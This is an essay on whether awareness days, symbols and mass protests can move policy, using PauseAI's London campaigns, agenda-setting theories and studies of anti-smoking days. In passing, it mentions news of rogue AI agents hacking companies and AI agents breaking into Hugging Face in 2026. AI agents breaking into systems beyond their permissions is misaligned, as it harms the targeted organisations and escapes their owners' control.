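# Can awareness days, symbols and mass campaigns change policy on emerging technology risks?

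## What these campaigns are and how they might reach policy

For decades, campaigners on health and environmental risks have used the same few public tactics: awareness days, symbols such as ribbons and clocks, slogans, and marches on the capital. They hope that once enough people know about a problem, governments will take it up, fund work on it or pass laws, but governments often do none of these. Rochon and Mazmanian (1993), in *Social Movements and the Policy Process*, noted that movements frequently fail to win the policy changes they want, even after impressive shows of public support.

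People who want governments to restrain advanced artificial intelligence now use these tactics, so the record of older campaigns is relevant to what they can expect. PauseAI, a group that wants governments to stop companies from building the next generation of AI, held its first British protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Two people took part, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts turnout at the group's London rally on November 21, 2026 at around 1,000, while *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026), by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reports only hundreds. On December 5, the climate group Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK organized a march in which hundreds of people walked through central London behind giant satirical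 heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. There is also a proposal for a yearly *Pause AI Day*.

"Advanced AI risk" is shorthand for several dangers. People might misuse a capable system, for instance to make a pathogen or attack a power grid, or systems that act on their own might slip out of human control. In the extreme case, either might kill everyone. These dangers are awkward to campaign on because most of the harm lies in the future, which leaves organizers few victims to point to. The way the harm would come about is also abstract, and people dispute how likely it is. International Business Times UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) covered a September protest at Downing Street that followed a warning from a researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, of a greater than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. Foot, writing the same week, reported that some sceptics took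 such announcements for a marketing ploy. *Campaign for AI safety please join me*, an early appeal on the forum LessWrong for a proposed campaign that then consisted of the writer and his wife, pointed to the laughter that met a question about the subject at a White House press conference.

### The tactics, and who can start them

An *observance*, commonly called an "awareness day", is a fixed day, week or month that a government, an international body or campaigners set aside for an issue. For example, members of the World Health Organization declared December 1 World AIDS Day (UN News, *Counting down the days*, 2024).

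Anyone can start an awareness day, and a charity needs little more than a date and a press release. Official observances take longer. At the UN, a member state proposes a day and the General Assembly decides by consensus, according to the UN's own page on international days, though specialized agencies such as UNESCO proclaim some days themselves. IPS's *The UN's "International Days" Range from the Sublime to the Ridiculous* (2025) gives the UN's own count as 218 international days, including World Tuna Day and the International Day of the Arabian Leopard. Member states have grown tired of the growing number. Under the UN General Assembly's *Revitalization of the work of the General Assembly* (2025), a September resolution, the Assembly will not consider new proposals during its eighty-first and eighty-second sessions. A General Assembly day for AI risk therefore could not come up before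 the session that opens in September 2028, though a specialized agency could presumably still proclaim one.

A permanent national observance in the United States, such as Poison Prevention Week, requires an act of Congress. A one-time recognition needs only a simple resolution, which one chamber can pass and which does not go to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Recognition of Commemorative Days, Weeks, and Months* (2024) reports that members have introduced more than 9,300 measures for dated commemorations since the Congress of 1991–92. The House banned such measures from its own business in 1995, but the Senate has no such rule. The Congressional Research Service explains that they appeal to members partly as a way to signal shared values to constituents. A senator's support for a week about an issue is therefore weak evidence that the senator would vote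 for a regulator or a budget line.

Organizers also want different things from an observance. Purtle and Roman (2015) reported in *Health awareness days* that the official American calendar of health observances has nearly 200 entries. Largent's *Happy National Health Observances!* lists aims for such campaigns that include early detection, donations for research, changed habits, support groups for patients and influence on legislators. A cancer day that sends people to a clinic is useful even if no law follows. An AI day has to achieve nearly all of its benefit through policy, because no screening test or change of diet protects a person from a loss of control over AI.

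A *symbol* is an image, object or color that stands for a cause, like the cancer ribbons in the chart at the top of Drexel University's *Today is [Insert Health Issue Here] Awareness Day*. A *branding campaign* is a sustained effort to tie an issue to a recognizable name, symbol, slogan or image. The National Football League runs one for breast cancer, "A Crucial Catch", which Largent cites when describing complaints that the cause has become commercialized. *Token support* is a visible act for a cause that takes little effort, such as wearing a ribbon or sharing a post. *Mobilization* means turning concern into action, such as signing a petition, writing to a representative, marching or voting on the issue. A *mass mobilization*, like the November rally in London, gets many people to act together. These categories overlap. Earth Day, for example, began in 1970 as both an observance and a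 mass mobilization.

Whatever tactic they use, organizers have to choose a *frame*, the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, and so the terms in which people judge it. An *extinction frame* presents advanced AI mainly as a threat to human survival. The messages at two London marches differed. Anadolu described one placard at the November march about the stupidest way to die and another about there still being time to regulate. The December marchers also wanted AI regulation, but they wanted a halt to data center expansion on environmental grounds as well. People who saw different marches could come away with quite different ideas of the problem.

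### From exposure to enforcement

Suppose the November march holds up a bus carrying a nurse. She is now within reach of the message, which is *exposure*. If she reads a placard, the campaign has her *attention*. She may come to think that advanced AI is dangerous, which is *concern*. *Salience* is how important people consider an issue relative to other issues, as distinct from how worried they say they are when asked about it. The nurse can be worried about AI and still vote on hospital pay. If the issue ranks high enough with her that she writes to her member of Parliament, she has reached *mobilization*.

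The next steps happen inside institutions. Enough letters, or the right ones, may put AI on the *policy agenda*, the problems that officials and legislators are seriously working on. For example, a committee might open an inquiry, or a minister might assign staff to draft a bill. *Adoption* comes when Parliament passes the bill or the Treasury funds the program. *Enforcement* comes when an inspector with legal powers visits a company and can penalize it.

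The personal half of this chain is an old idea in advertising. *The Development of the Hierarchy of Effects*, a history of such models, includes William McGuire's 1969 version, which runs from the presentation of a message through attention, comprehension, yielding and retention to behavior. People drop out at each step. If half the people at each stage went on to the next (an invented figure), only one in 32 of those exposed would act. Many campaigns seem to fall short at the start. The review *Exposure* concludes that in public health, the amount of exposure a campaign achieves predicts its success better than the quality of its messages does.

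The order is not fixed, either. *Marketing communication hierarchy effects*, a paper from Stanford's business school, describes situations in which people act first and change their attitude afterwards. For example, a student may go to a march because her friends are going, and only afterwards work out what she thinks. A *focusing event* (a sudden, visible harm that the public and officials notice at the same time) can also put an issue in front of ministers before any campaigner has mobilized anyone.

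Policy also affects public attention and protest. In Taiwan, searches for "working hours" rose for 38 months after amendments to the labor law, while searches for "overwork" rose for only 10 months after reports of suspected overwork cases, according to *Exploring Public Awareness of Overwork Prevention With Big Data From Google Trends*. Someone looking only at the searches and the law might have concluded that public interest caused the amendments. Meyer (2003), in *Social Movements and Public Policy*, describes a longer example, the American draft during the Vietnam War. Conscription gave the antiwar movement recruits, targets and a tactic, the burning of draft cards. The government responded by giving 18-year-olds the vote and introducing a draft lottery, and later ended the draft, after which the movement lost some of its most zealous recruits. Amenta et al. (2010) also argue that movements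 and states influence each other.

So the chain is best used as a checklist of things that have to happen somewhere, and success at one link is poor evidence of success at the next. The clearest example is women's suffrage. King, Cornwall and Dahlin (2005), in *Winning Woman Suffrage One Step at a Time*, studied suffrage bills in American state legislatures and found that suffragists got legislators to take up the issue, but differences in the movement's tactics and organization mattered less once a bill came to a vote. They argue that each stage has stricter rules and larger consequences than the one before, so movements run out of resources and legislators withdraw support that had been easy to give. Adopted policies must then be implemented, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats as a separate phase, where a gap often opens between the policy on paper and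 the results.

Campaigners and institutions tend to measure the early links in the chain, which are easier to count. The United Nations gauges the impact of its international days by visits to its web pages and engagement in different regions and languages, which measure attention. PauseAI's organizers focus on a later link, the step from mobilization to the policy agenda. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, they describe their work as building a constituency that makes an adequate policy "politically reachable" when someone proposes it and durable after it passes, and they argue that a movement needs one clear demand to rally behind. Meyer found the research on this step thin, because public policy scholars often assign movements a role in setting the agenda but rarely specify how they do it.

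A campaign can also harm its own cause. *Backlash* means that the campaign itself measurably turns people against the cause, the campaigners or the policy. *Trivialization* means that the way campaigners symbolize or celebrate an issue makes people take it less seriously or put less effort into it later. Both are claims about effects, so they need evidence. A serious day may look undignified on the same calendar as World Tuna Day, but this counts as trivialization only if people then take the serious issue less seriously.

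### What each kind of study can establish

In a before-and-after comparison, researchers take a measure such as web searches, news stories or clinic visits and compare its level before and after a campaign. *Using Google Trends to assess the impact of global public health days* is one such study of searches for health information in Central and South America. The method works best for short, sharp effects. A jump in searches on the same date every year, and at no other time, is probably due to the awareness day, but a gradual rise in concern over twelve months could be due to anything else that happened in that period.

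A *natural experiment* is a study that uses chance variation in the world, such as rain on the day of a rally, in place of random assignment. Where it rains has nothing to do with local politics, so researchers can compare what happened later in towns where rain kept people at home with what happened in dry towns. The comparison isolates the effect of a bigger turnout, but it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had called a rally anywhere.

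In a *survey experiment*, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different messages, then compare their answers or actions. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups beyond sampling noise is an effect of the message. But the setting is artificial: respondents read the text because that is the task, usually with no opponent responding, and give their views minutes later. The researcher provides the exposure and much of the attention, and a real campaign can lose most of its audience at those steps.

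A case history follows one campaign through documents, interviews and votes, sometimes for decades. It can cover a policy's adoption and enforcement, which a questionnaire cannot, but it can't show what would have happened without the campaign. The clearest evidence of cause and effect mostly concerns survey answers, while much of what researchers know about laws and budgets comes from narrative accounts. Natural experiments fall in between, because researchers can sometimes use them to study effects on elections and legislators' votes.

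### Three traps

Campaigns tend to start or grow when concern is already rising. For example, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days in September 2026, Foot reported, after news stories about rogue AI agents hacking companies and the warnings of a 10% chance of extinction. The group then demonstrated at Downing Street on the same day that Louise Haigh, the deputy to the prime minister, told a trade union congress in Brighton that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of developing the technology. This timing does not show that the protest influenced her statement, because the same news could have prompted both, and she referred to developers' warnings rather than the protesters'.

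Famous campaigns are mostly famous because they succeeded. A reader who studies only those cannot tell whether failed campaigns used the same tactics. Researchers can address this by choosing cases before looking at the results. Meyer describes how the sociologist William Gamson did this in the 1970s. Gamson identified 53 representative groups that had challenged the American political system between 1800 and 1945, then assessed whether each had won recognition as a legitimate player and whether it had won any of its policy claims. Critics still argued over how he defined success. Few writers on awareness campaigns have chosen their cases this carefully, and a campaign that failed early may have left hardly any record to find.

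People also don't always do what they say they will, so a respondent who tells a pollster she would write to her representative about AI may never write. Even real actions differ greatly in the effort they take. The tens of thousands of sign-ups in September were followed by a November rally of about 1,000 people, on the higher of the two counts. Many of those who signed may live far from London, but marching also takes a day rather than the minute needed to sign up. Researchers can narrow the gap between what people say and what they do by giving respondents an actual petition to sign or letter to send and counting how many do it, though this doesn't show whether anyone in government read the letter.

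## What theories of the policy agenda predict

A legislator who reads a campaign letter could spend the same time on housing, pensions or a hospital closure. Political scientists have several theories of why a few problems get onto the policy agenda and most do not. They developed these theories mainly from American cases and rarely with awareness days in mind, so applying them to a fixed date requires inference.

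### How public attention rises and fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an *issue-attention cycle* with five stages. In the *pre-problem stage*, a problem exists and alarms a few experts or interest groups, but the public has barely noticed it. The second stage, *alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm*, often follows a dramatic series of events. People are frightened, but they expect politicians to fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, *realizing the cost of significant progress*, they learn that a solution would take a lot of money and hurt large groups who benefit from the current situation. Downs's example was smog, much of which came from the cars that millions of Americans used to get around. During the *gradual decline of intense public interest*, some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about a frightening problem and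 others get bored, while a newer issue usually competes for their attention. In the *post-problem stage*, the issue drifts in and out of the news.

Downs thought an issue in this last stage was still better off than one the public had never discovered, because during the surge of public interest governments set up agencies and programs that usually survive it. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for the War on Poverty and still running when he wrote. The office was gone within a decade, but Head Start, the preschool program it launched, outlived it by many years.

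Downs relied on his own impressions of American politics. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea by coding 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organization. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. Environmental policy was the most concentrated, with 67% of its events in the 1970s. Activity peaked during or just after the period of greatest public concern. In five areas that peaked in the middle of the period studied, including defense and welfare, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. This supports Downs's claim that a surge of attention can have lasting effects. But founding or replacing an agency is only a rough sign of policy, and the federal government grew a great deal over those decades, so part of the 66% increase may be unrelated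 to public attention.

If Downs was right, an awareness day is most useful during the surge of alarm, when organizers can turn people's interest into an agency, a budget line or a law. Three years later, the same day would reach people who are bored or discouraged, and the date itself would offer them nothing new. But Downs did not think that every problem goes through the cycle. Those that do usually hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and lack lasting excitement. Advanced AI has many beneficiaries, including people who use the products and investors who hope to profit from them. But it may stay exciting for longer than poverty or smog did, because companies keep releasing new systems, and each release can bring the subject back into the news without help from campaigners.

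### Windows, images and shocks

John Kingdon, a political scientist who interviewed people working on federal health and transportation policy, studied how attention turns into proposals that officials take seriously. In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, he described three "streams" of activity that run largely independently. In the *problem stream*, officials come to see some condition as a problem. In the *policy stream*, specialists develop and argue over proposals, often for years before anyone influential wants one. The *politics stream* includes elections, changes of government and the national mood. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe a *policy window* as an often brief opportunity to join the three streams. The people who join them are *policy entrepreneurs*, advocates who have a proposal ready and wait for a problem to attach it to.

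Commons Library's guide for campaigners, *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, lists things that open a policy window, including a new problem, a change of administration and a shift in the national mood. The window can close because the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, key people change jobs or no single proposal emerges.

In Kingdon's theory, an awareness day works mainly on the problem stream. It may remind a minister that AI could be dangerous, but if the organizers disagree about what the minister should do, the policy window may close before they settle on a proposal. Attention often moves on before officials have time to draft one from scratch. The theory therefore favors a day that promotes a finished bill. The date also matters. An anniversary will coincide with an open window only by luck, but some windows are predictable, such as a yearly budget or a new parliament, and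 organizers could hold their day a few weeks before one.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wanted to explain why policy on an issue can stay almost the same for decades and then change abruptly. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* notes that the same institutions produce both many small adjustments and a significant number of radical departures. Legislators can attend to only a few issues at a time, so they leave most to *policy subsystems*, small groups of committee members, agency officials and industry representatives who know a subject and mostly agree about it. An issue's *policy image* is the common understanding of what it is about and whether it is good or bad. A favorable image helps keep outsiders away. If the image worsens, opponents can take the issue to another *venue*, an institution with some authority over it, such as a court, a state legislature or a rival committee. Baumgartner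 and Jones (1991) wrote in *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* that this change of venue "can lead to dramatic reversals in policy outcomes".

By this reasoning, an awareness day could have no visible effect for nineteen years and then contribute to a large policy change in the twentieth. An evaluator who compared policy before and after each year's event would probably report nineteen failures. Short evaluations can therefore miss a campaign's contribution, but organizers who have achieved nothing can also always claim that success is near, and no evidence could disprove this. Evaluators would learn more from signs that should appear before policy changes, such as worse press for the industry, or courts and committees taking up an issue they used to leave alone.

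Attention can also help a campaign's opponents. Baumgartner and Jones observed that a wave of enthusiasm for a technology leads governments to set up bodies that promote it, while a wave of criticism tends to break up existing policy arrangements. An awareness day that gets people talking about how powerful AI will become could persuade some ministers to subsidize it.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, visible and fairly rare event that does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and concentrates that harm in one place or community. An awareness day meets almost none of these criteria, because it is scheduled in advance and involves no event other than the campaign. But Birkland also found that disasters varied widely in their effect on the agenda, depending partly on whether an organized group was ready to use them. For example, Congress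 passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Members already had bills to work from because they had been arguing over liability for oil spills for more than a decade.

### When opinion moves officials

Officials may take up a problem without doing what the public wants. A 2003 review of studies in major journals concluded that public opinion has a substantial effect on policy, and a larger one on more salient issues. The effect remained strong after researchers accounted for the activities of parties, interest groups and elites. The review also warned of limits to how far these conclusions generalize. One likely reason is that pollsters mostly ask about issues that are already prominent. Researchers therefore know least about obscure issues, where officials probably have the most freedom to ignore the public.

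The usual explanation for the effect of salience is electoral. According to *tackling pollution (chapter 2, Layzer)*, a set of notes on an environmental politics textbook, ordinary legislators join in on highly salient issues to gain credit, or at least to avoid blame. This requires some voters to care enough to change their vote and to be able to find out what the legislator did. A nurse who worries about AI but votes on hospital pay gives her member of Parliament little reason to act on AI. The notes also describe presidents and aspiring presidents as the politicians most likely to embrace issues with broad public benefits. An American campaign on AI might therefore get further with presidential candidates than with individual members of Congress.

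In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page reached a much bleaker conclusion about public influence. They took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and recorded whether each change happened within four years. On their own, the preferences of people on middle incomes predicted policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When they added the preferences of people at the 90th income percentile and the positions of interest groups, the coefficient for middle incomes fell to 0.03, and the coefficient for the affluent was 0.76. Business groups had substantial independent influence, while mass-based groups, the closest category to an organization like PauseAI, had little or none.

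A published reply disputed the near-zero figure. Middle-income and affluent citizens usually want the same things (their preferences correlate at 0.78 even after Gilens and Page's corrections), so it is hard to separate their influence on policy. In simulations with that much overlap, the method often estimated essentially no influence for middle-income citizens when they had some, including in more than a fifth of trials where their true coefficient was about 0.4. In the actual data, when the two groups disagreed, each got its way about equally often.

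So Gilens and Page did not show that ordinary people's opinions are irrelevant. The simulations have no bearing on their result for mass-based groups, however, and the data show a strong bias toward the status quo whichever side is right. When at least 80% of middle-income Americans favored a change, it happened only 47% of the time, and the figure for the affluent was little higher, at 52%. The charts in Sunlight Foundation's *American Oligarchy* (2014) show that policies seldom pass when many powerful interest groups oppose them. Gilens and Page cite an older suggestion by E. E. Schattschneider that business groups tend to beat ordinary citizens when a conflict is narrow and few people can see it. A campaign that draws public attention to a conflict could reduce this advantage, at least while the attention lasts.

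Winning a policy change can also reduce public pressure for more. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that people judge policy relative to what they already have. In his model, R = P* − P, where P* is the amount of policy the public prefers, P is the amount it has, and R is the remaining demand for more. If the government does more and P* stays the same, R falls. Wlezien tested this on American spending from 1977 to 1991, measuring demand as the percentage of people who said the government spent too little minus the percentage who said it spent too much. Each 1% increase in defense appropriations, after inflation, went with a fall of 2.7 points in this measure. For social programs the fall was only 0.18 points, and people mostly reacted to social spending as a whole rather than to the health or education budget.

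Wlezien's explanation was that people had less information about social budgets than about defense. Later work supports the idea that people learn about policy from the news. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka report that newspaper and television coverage gives a good indication of which way policy is heading, and that the public as a whole adjusts to it, including people who don't follow politics closely.

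These results concern spending and may not carry over to regulation. If they do, a weak but well-publicized AI law could satisfy much of the demand for a strong one, because people would hear that the government had acted and few would know the details. Attendance at the next awareness day might then fall. In a before-and-after comparison, that fall could look like backlash against the campaign, even though the law caused it. A public that reacts to policy also does not necessarily get the policy it wants. Bartels (2008) argued in *The Opinion-Policy Disconnect* that studies of how policy shifts with opinion may overlook large and lasting gaps between the two.

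### The case for and against a fixed date

Focusing events work in large part because they are surprising. An observance is expected, so journalists can prepare the same story every year and then drop the subject. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist, complained in *Environmentalism Isn’t a Fad, but a Bedrock Story* (Los Angeles Times, 1995) that the media had come to discuss the environment only on Earth Day, after which they declared it a defunct issue.

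A scheduled event may hold attention for longer if governments have something to decide at it. Sky News started a daily climate show in April 2021, seven months before the UN climate conference in Glasgow. According to *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?* (2022), the channel moved the show from 8:30 in the evening to 3:30 in the afternoon after about a year, although it also promised a new weekend program. The move suggests that interest had faded, but it was one broadcaster's decision and may have had other causes.

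The main argument for a fixed date is that it helps a group stay ready for focusing events, which come without notice. A group that starts looking for members, speakers, friendly legislators and a bill after the event may not be ready until the policy window has closed. An annual day gives organizers a reason to renew all of these every year. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, a group with an active coalition and an up-to-date draft bill could have been calling legislators the same week. Organizers can also build a day on a shock that has already happened, as the organizers of the first Earth Day did after the 1969 Santa Barbara oil spill.

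However, two paid staff could keep a bill up to date without an awareness day, and the day takes money and volunteers away from lobbying. Its value depends largely on whether it recruits people who stay involved. If the group has more active local chapters after each year's event, holding it every year is achieving something the two staff probably couldn't. If the same few hundred people turn up and go home, the money might be better spent on a lawyer to improve the bill.

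### Why a large gain in awareness can produce few letters

An example with invented numbers shows how many people a campaign can lose between exposure and mobilization. A legislator's district has 500,000 adults, and an awareness day on AI reaches 40% of them. The table follows these people through each step, then does the same for a day with twice the reach and for an organized group with 2,000 members in the district. Each percentage in the table is the share of the remaining people who go on to the next step.

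| Step | Awareness day | Same day, twice the reach | Organized group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults at the start | 500,000 | 500,000 | 2,000 |
| See the message | 40%: 200,000 | 80%: 400,000 | 100%: 2,000 |
| Pay attention to it | 50%: 100,000 | 50%: 200,000 | 90%: 1,800 |
| Are concerned | 40%: 40,000 | 40%: 80,000 | 100%: 1,800 |
| Rank the issue highly | 10%: 4,000 | 10%: 8,000 | 50%: 900 |
| Write to the legislator | 5%: 200 | 5%: 400 | 50%: 450 |

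For the original day, the shares multiply to 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0004, or one letter for every 2,500 adults. Doubling the reach gets another 100,000 people, a fifth of the district, to pay attention. Most awareness campaigns would welcome that result, but it adds only 200 letters. Even 200 is generous, because the people a campaign reaches last are probably the least interested. If the newcomers were half as likely to rank the issue highly, and those who did were half as likely to write, they would send 50 letters.

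Doubling any share in the chain doubles the number of letters, but some shares have more room to grow than others. Reach can rise from 40% to 100% at most, which would multiply the letters by two and a half. The share of highly motivated people who write could rise tenfold, from 5% to 50%, if volunteers helped them in person. A focusing event might raise several shares at once. If it tripled the share of people who rank the issue highly and doubled the share of those people who write, the original day would produce 1,200 letters without reaching more people.

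The organized group makes up 0.4% of the district but sends more letters than the awareness day generates at twice its usual reach. Mancur Olson's "free rider" argument, which Gilens and Page summarize, helps explain why such groups are unusual. When a benefit is spread thinly across a large public, each person gains little by working for it and can leave the work to others. People with a lot at stake have more reason to act, and organizers can contact a few thousand of them individually. The same reasoning applies to opponents. If 2,000 people in the district work for an AI company and think a bill threatens their jobs, they might send 450 letters against it.

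The letters then have to influence the institutions that make law. Suppose that 450 letters double the chance of a committee hearing, from 5% to 10%, and that one hearing in ten leads to a law. The chance of a law then rises from 0.5% to 1%. If the danger is as great as some AI campaigners believe, that half a percentage point could easily justify the cost of the campaign, but it would be much too small for a researcher to detect in one country's laws.

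## What awareness days measurably change

Few studies measure the effects of awareness days, and most of those look at early effects such as searches and helpline calls. Purtle and Roman counted nearly 200 entries on the official American health calendar and found that members of Congress had introduced more than 145 awareness-day bills since 2005. To find out what evidence supported this activity, they searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for English-language articles with "awareness day" or "awareness days" in the title or abstract.

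Purtle and Roman found 74 articles that mentioned awareness days, according to Ewing, in *Today is [Insert Health Issue Here] Awareness Day*, but only five evaluated a day's effects. All five had appeared since 2006, and none concerned an American day. The other articles were editorials promoting a day or studies of something else that mentioned one. By November 2015, Purtle and Roman had found 80 articles, including six evaluations, most of which compared what people knew before the day and shortly after it. None of the 80 explicitly identified a theory of how a day would improve anyone's health.

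The search probably missed some evidence. Studies of No Smoking Day in England and World No Tobacco Day in Latin America were already in print, but their abstracts don't use the phrase "awareness day". A political scientist who studied a day's effect on legislators might also have published in a journal that PubMed doesn't cover. So more than five evaluations existed, though probably still very few for nearly 200 observances.

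Purtle and Roman also objected that most awareness days try to change what individuals know and do. In their review, they warned that the days may "reinforce ideologies of individual responsibility" for illness. Purtle gave the example of a poor family without a car, living miles from a supermarket in a house with lead paint. More knowledge would not remove the paint, but stricter enforcement of lead laws might. Purtle thought awareness days could do a lot of good if they pushed for specific policies. *Great American Smokeout* (2019), a notice in a weekly report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), shows the more usual approach. It tells smokers that counseling and medication improve their chances of quitting, and gives them a number to call.

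Studies of short-term knowledge can't settle whether awareness days make people blame the sick. A researcher could test this by asking people before and after a cancer awareness day how responsible they hold patients, employers and polluters for the disease. The journal published two letters about the review, Strand's *Presuppositions underlying health awareness days* (2015) and Budnick's *Regarding health awareness days* (2015). *Purtle and Roman Respond* (2015) answers Strand's letter.

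### When the day is itself the legislation

A resolution naming a day is a policy output of a sort, since legislators draft and sometimes pass it, but it rarely obliges anyone to do anything. The Congressional Research Service found that commemorations tied to specific dates made up 3.3% of all measures introduced in Congress between 1991 and 2022. Most were simple resolutions. House members kept introducing dated commemorations after the 1995 ban by moving the date into the preamble, as in a resolution supporting Williams Syndrome Awareness Month.

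National Public Health Week shows how little can follow from an awareness week. Representative Lucille Roybal-Allard introduced a resolution supporting it on March 22, 2018, and the House sent it to a health subcommittee the next day. ProPublica's *H.RES.805* (2018) records no major action after that and lists ten similar measures in other Congresses. The Los Angeles Times' *Why stop with simple recognition?* (2010) quotes Roybal-Allard explaining an earlier version by saying that many of Americans' choices "directly determine how long we live", the emphasis that Purtle and Roman criticized. The American Public Health Association (2020) reported that the 2020 version also encouraged more resources for public health, but a House resolution cannot appropriate money.

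Such resolutions could replace substantive law if legislators use them to satisfy constituents and then feel free to vote against funding. They could also help bring it about if they get legislators to make public commitments that advocates can later hold them to. Roybal-Allard had co-chaired the Congressional Public Health Caucus since 2006, so her resolutions probably reflected an existing commitment and had neither effect.

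We can't tell from the total of 145 bills which of these possibilities is right. A researcher would have to compare the sponsors' later votes on health spending with those of similar members who sponsored none. The House ban doesn't provide a clean test either. House members introduced 270 dated commemorations in 1993–94 and only 17 in the next Congress. If commemorations crowd out serious lawmaking, the House should then have produced more of it relative to the Senate. But Senate commemorations also fell, from 185 to 59, and Republicans took control of both chambers at the same time, which changed much else in Congress.

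### Measuring a day against a forecast

Search engines and news archives give evaluators a daily record of attention, which they can use to estimate what a day added. They fit a statistical model to the past figures, use it to forecast the day as it would have been without the campaign, and compare the forecast with what happened:

effect = (observed volume − forecast volume) / forecast volume

If the model forecasts 1,000 searches and people make 1,250, the effect is 250/1,000, or 25%. A yearly average would be a poor substitute for the forecast because interest in quitting smoking varies by season and day of the week.

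*Leveraging Big Data to Improve Health Awareness Campaigns* (Ayers, Westmaas and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to the Great American Smokeout. On the third Thursday of every November, the American Cancer Society encourages smokers to go a day without cigarettes and think about quitting for good. The paper used 2,191 days of data, from 2009 to 2014, on American newspaper stories, tweets, Google searches, visits to Wikipedia's page on quitting, and calls to state-sponsored quitlines. The 95% confidence interval in the table is roughly the range of effects that fits the data. If it includes zero, the day may have had no effect on that measure.

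| Measure | Change on the day of the Smokeout | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| News stories about quitting | +61% | 35% to 87% |
| Tweets about quitting | +13% | −21% to 48% |
| Google searches about quitting | +25% | 10% to 40% |
| Visits to the Wikipedia page | +22% | −26% to 67% |
| Calls to quitlines | +42% | 19% to 64% |

The Smokeout clearly got into the news and prompted some people to look for help. Searches rose by 37% around New Year's Day, when many smokers resolve to quit, and the Smokeout's effect was about two-thirds as large. That is impressive for a campaign that relies largely on press material and partner organizations.

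The effect was small in absolute numbers. The abstract reports about 61,000 extra acts of help-seeking each year, but the results section gives almost the same number for the whole period (42,600 searches, 4,600 Wikipedia visits and 13,400 calls). The detailed figures support the second reading, under which the Smokeout produced about 10,000 to 12,000 extra acts a year. According to the CDC notice, 34.2 million American adults smoked in 2018, so there was about one extra act for every 3,000 smokers. The true number may be somewhat higher because the call data covered only 28 states, but some of the searches may have come from teachers or journalists who did not smoke.

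It is also unclear how the day worked. Calls rose most (by 110%) in 2013, when news stories rose least, which is the opposite of what we would expect if news coverage led people to seek help. Searches did tend to rise with the news, but six Smokeouts are too few to establish the link. Ayers and colleagues suggested moving the event to the last Monday in February, because interest in quitting is highest in late winter and on Mondays. The Smokeout currently falls just before the holiday season, when interest is lowest.

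Coverage of the Smokeout seemed to decline over the period, perhaps partly because of the number of competing observances. Some publishers have become choosier about which observances they mention. *Notice to Readers* (2017) announced that from then on the CDC's weekly report would mention health events only when they related to one of its full reports.

### How long the attention lasts

The Smokeout study measured only the day itself, so it can't show whether people were still looking for help a week later. *Using Google Trends to assess the impact of global public health days*, the study of Central and South America, found that effects on searches were inconsistent and, where they occurred, short. The paper suggested that brief surges might still add up over the years. The forecasting method is badly suited to testing this, because if each year's campaign left public interest slightly higher,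 the next year's forecast would include that increase and the evaluator would subtract it.

*A Novel Evaluation of World No Tobacco Day in Latin America*, an earlier paper by some of the researchers behind the Smokeout study, examined seven countries. Around the day, news about quitting typically rose by 71%. Searches typically rose by 40%, ranging from 24% in Colombia to 84% in Venezuela. The researchers also used several increases in Mexico's cigarette tax as a comparison, and estimated that the day raised searches about as much as a 2.8% tax increase would. The confidence interval ran from −0.8% to 6.3%, so the comparison is rough. A tax also keeps cigarettes more expensive after the news coverage has stopped.

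In China, interest in quitting smoking lasted longer once the government had announced a policy. *Assessing the Impact of the National Smoking Ban in Indoor Public Places* tracked searches for "quit smoking" on Baidu, the country's main search engine. Searches surged after a May 2010 press conference about a coming ban, stayed near the new level, and surged again about a month after the ban took effect in 2011. Google searches peaked in February and April 2011 instead, so the exact timing is uncertain. But the Baidu pattern resembles the one in Taiwan, where people kept searching for "working hours" for years after the labor law changed. A campaign that wants lasting attention may do better by winning a policy than by repeating an awareness day.

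### From searching to quitting

The best evidence on behavior comes from Britain's No Smoking Day, though the measured effect depends heavily on the method. Owen and Youdan (2006), in *22 years on*, asked smokers afterwards what they had done. A week after the 2004 event, 70% of smokers were aware of it. Helplines typically received four times their usual number of calls on the day. The study estimated from a survey three months after the event that 85,000 people, or 0.7% of British smokers, had stopped on the day and were still not smoking.

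Some people who quit smoking around No Smoking Day would have quit anyway. To account for this, Kotz, Stapleton and colleagues compared survey responses from different months in *How cost-effective is 'No Smoking Day'?* From 2007 to 2009, 120 of 1,309 smokers and recent ex-smokers (9.2%) questioned in the month after the day reported a recent attempt to quit, compared with 170 of 2,672 (6.4%) in the months on either side. Across England's 8.5 million smokers, that 2.8-point difference comes to 238,000 extra attempts. Since most attempts fail, the study estimated that only 0.07% of smokers, or about 6,000 people, quit permanently because of the day.

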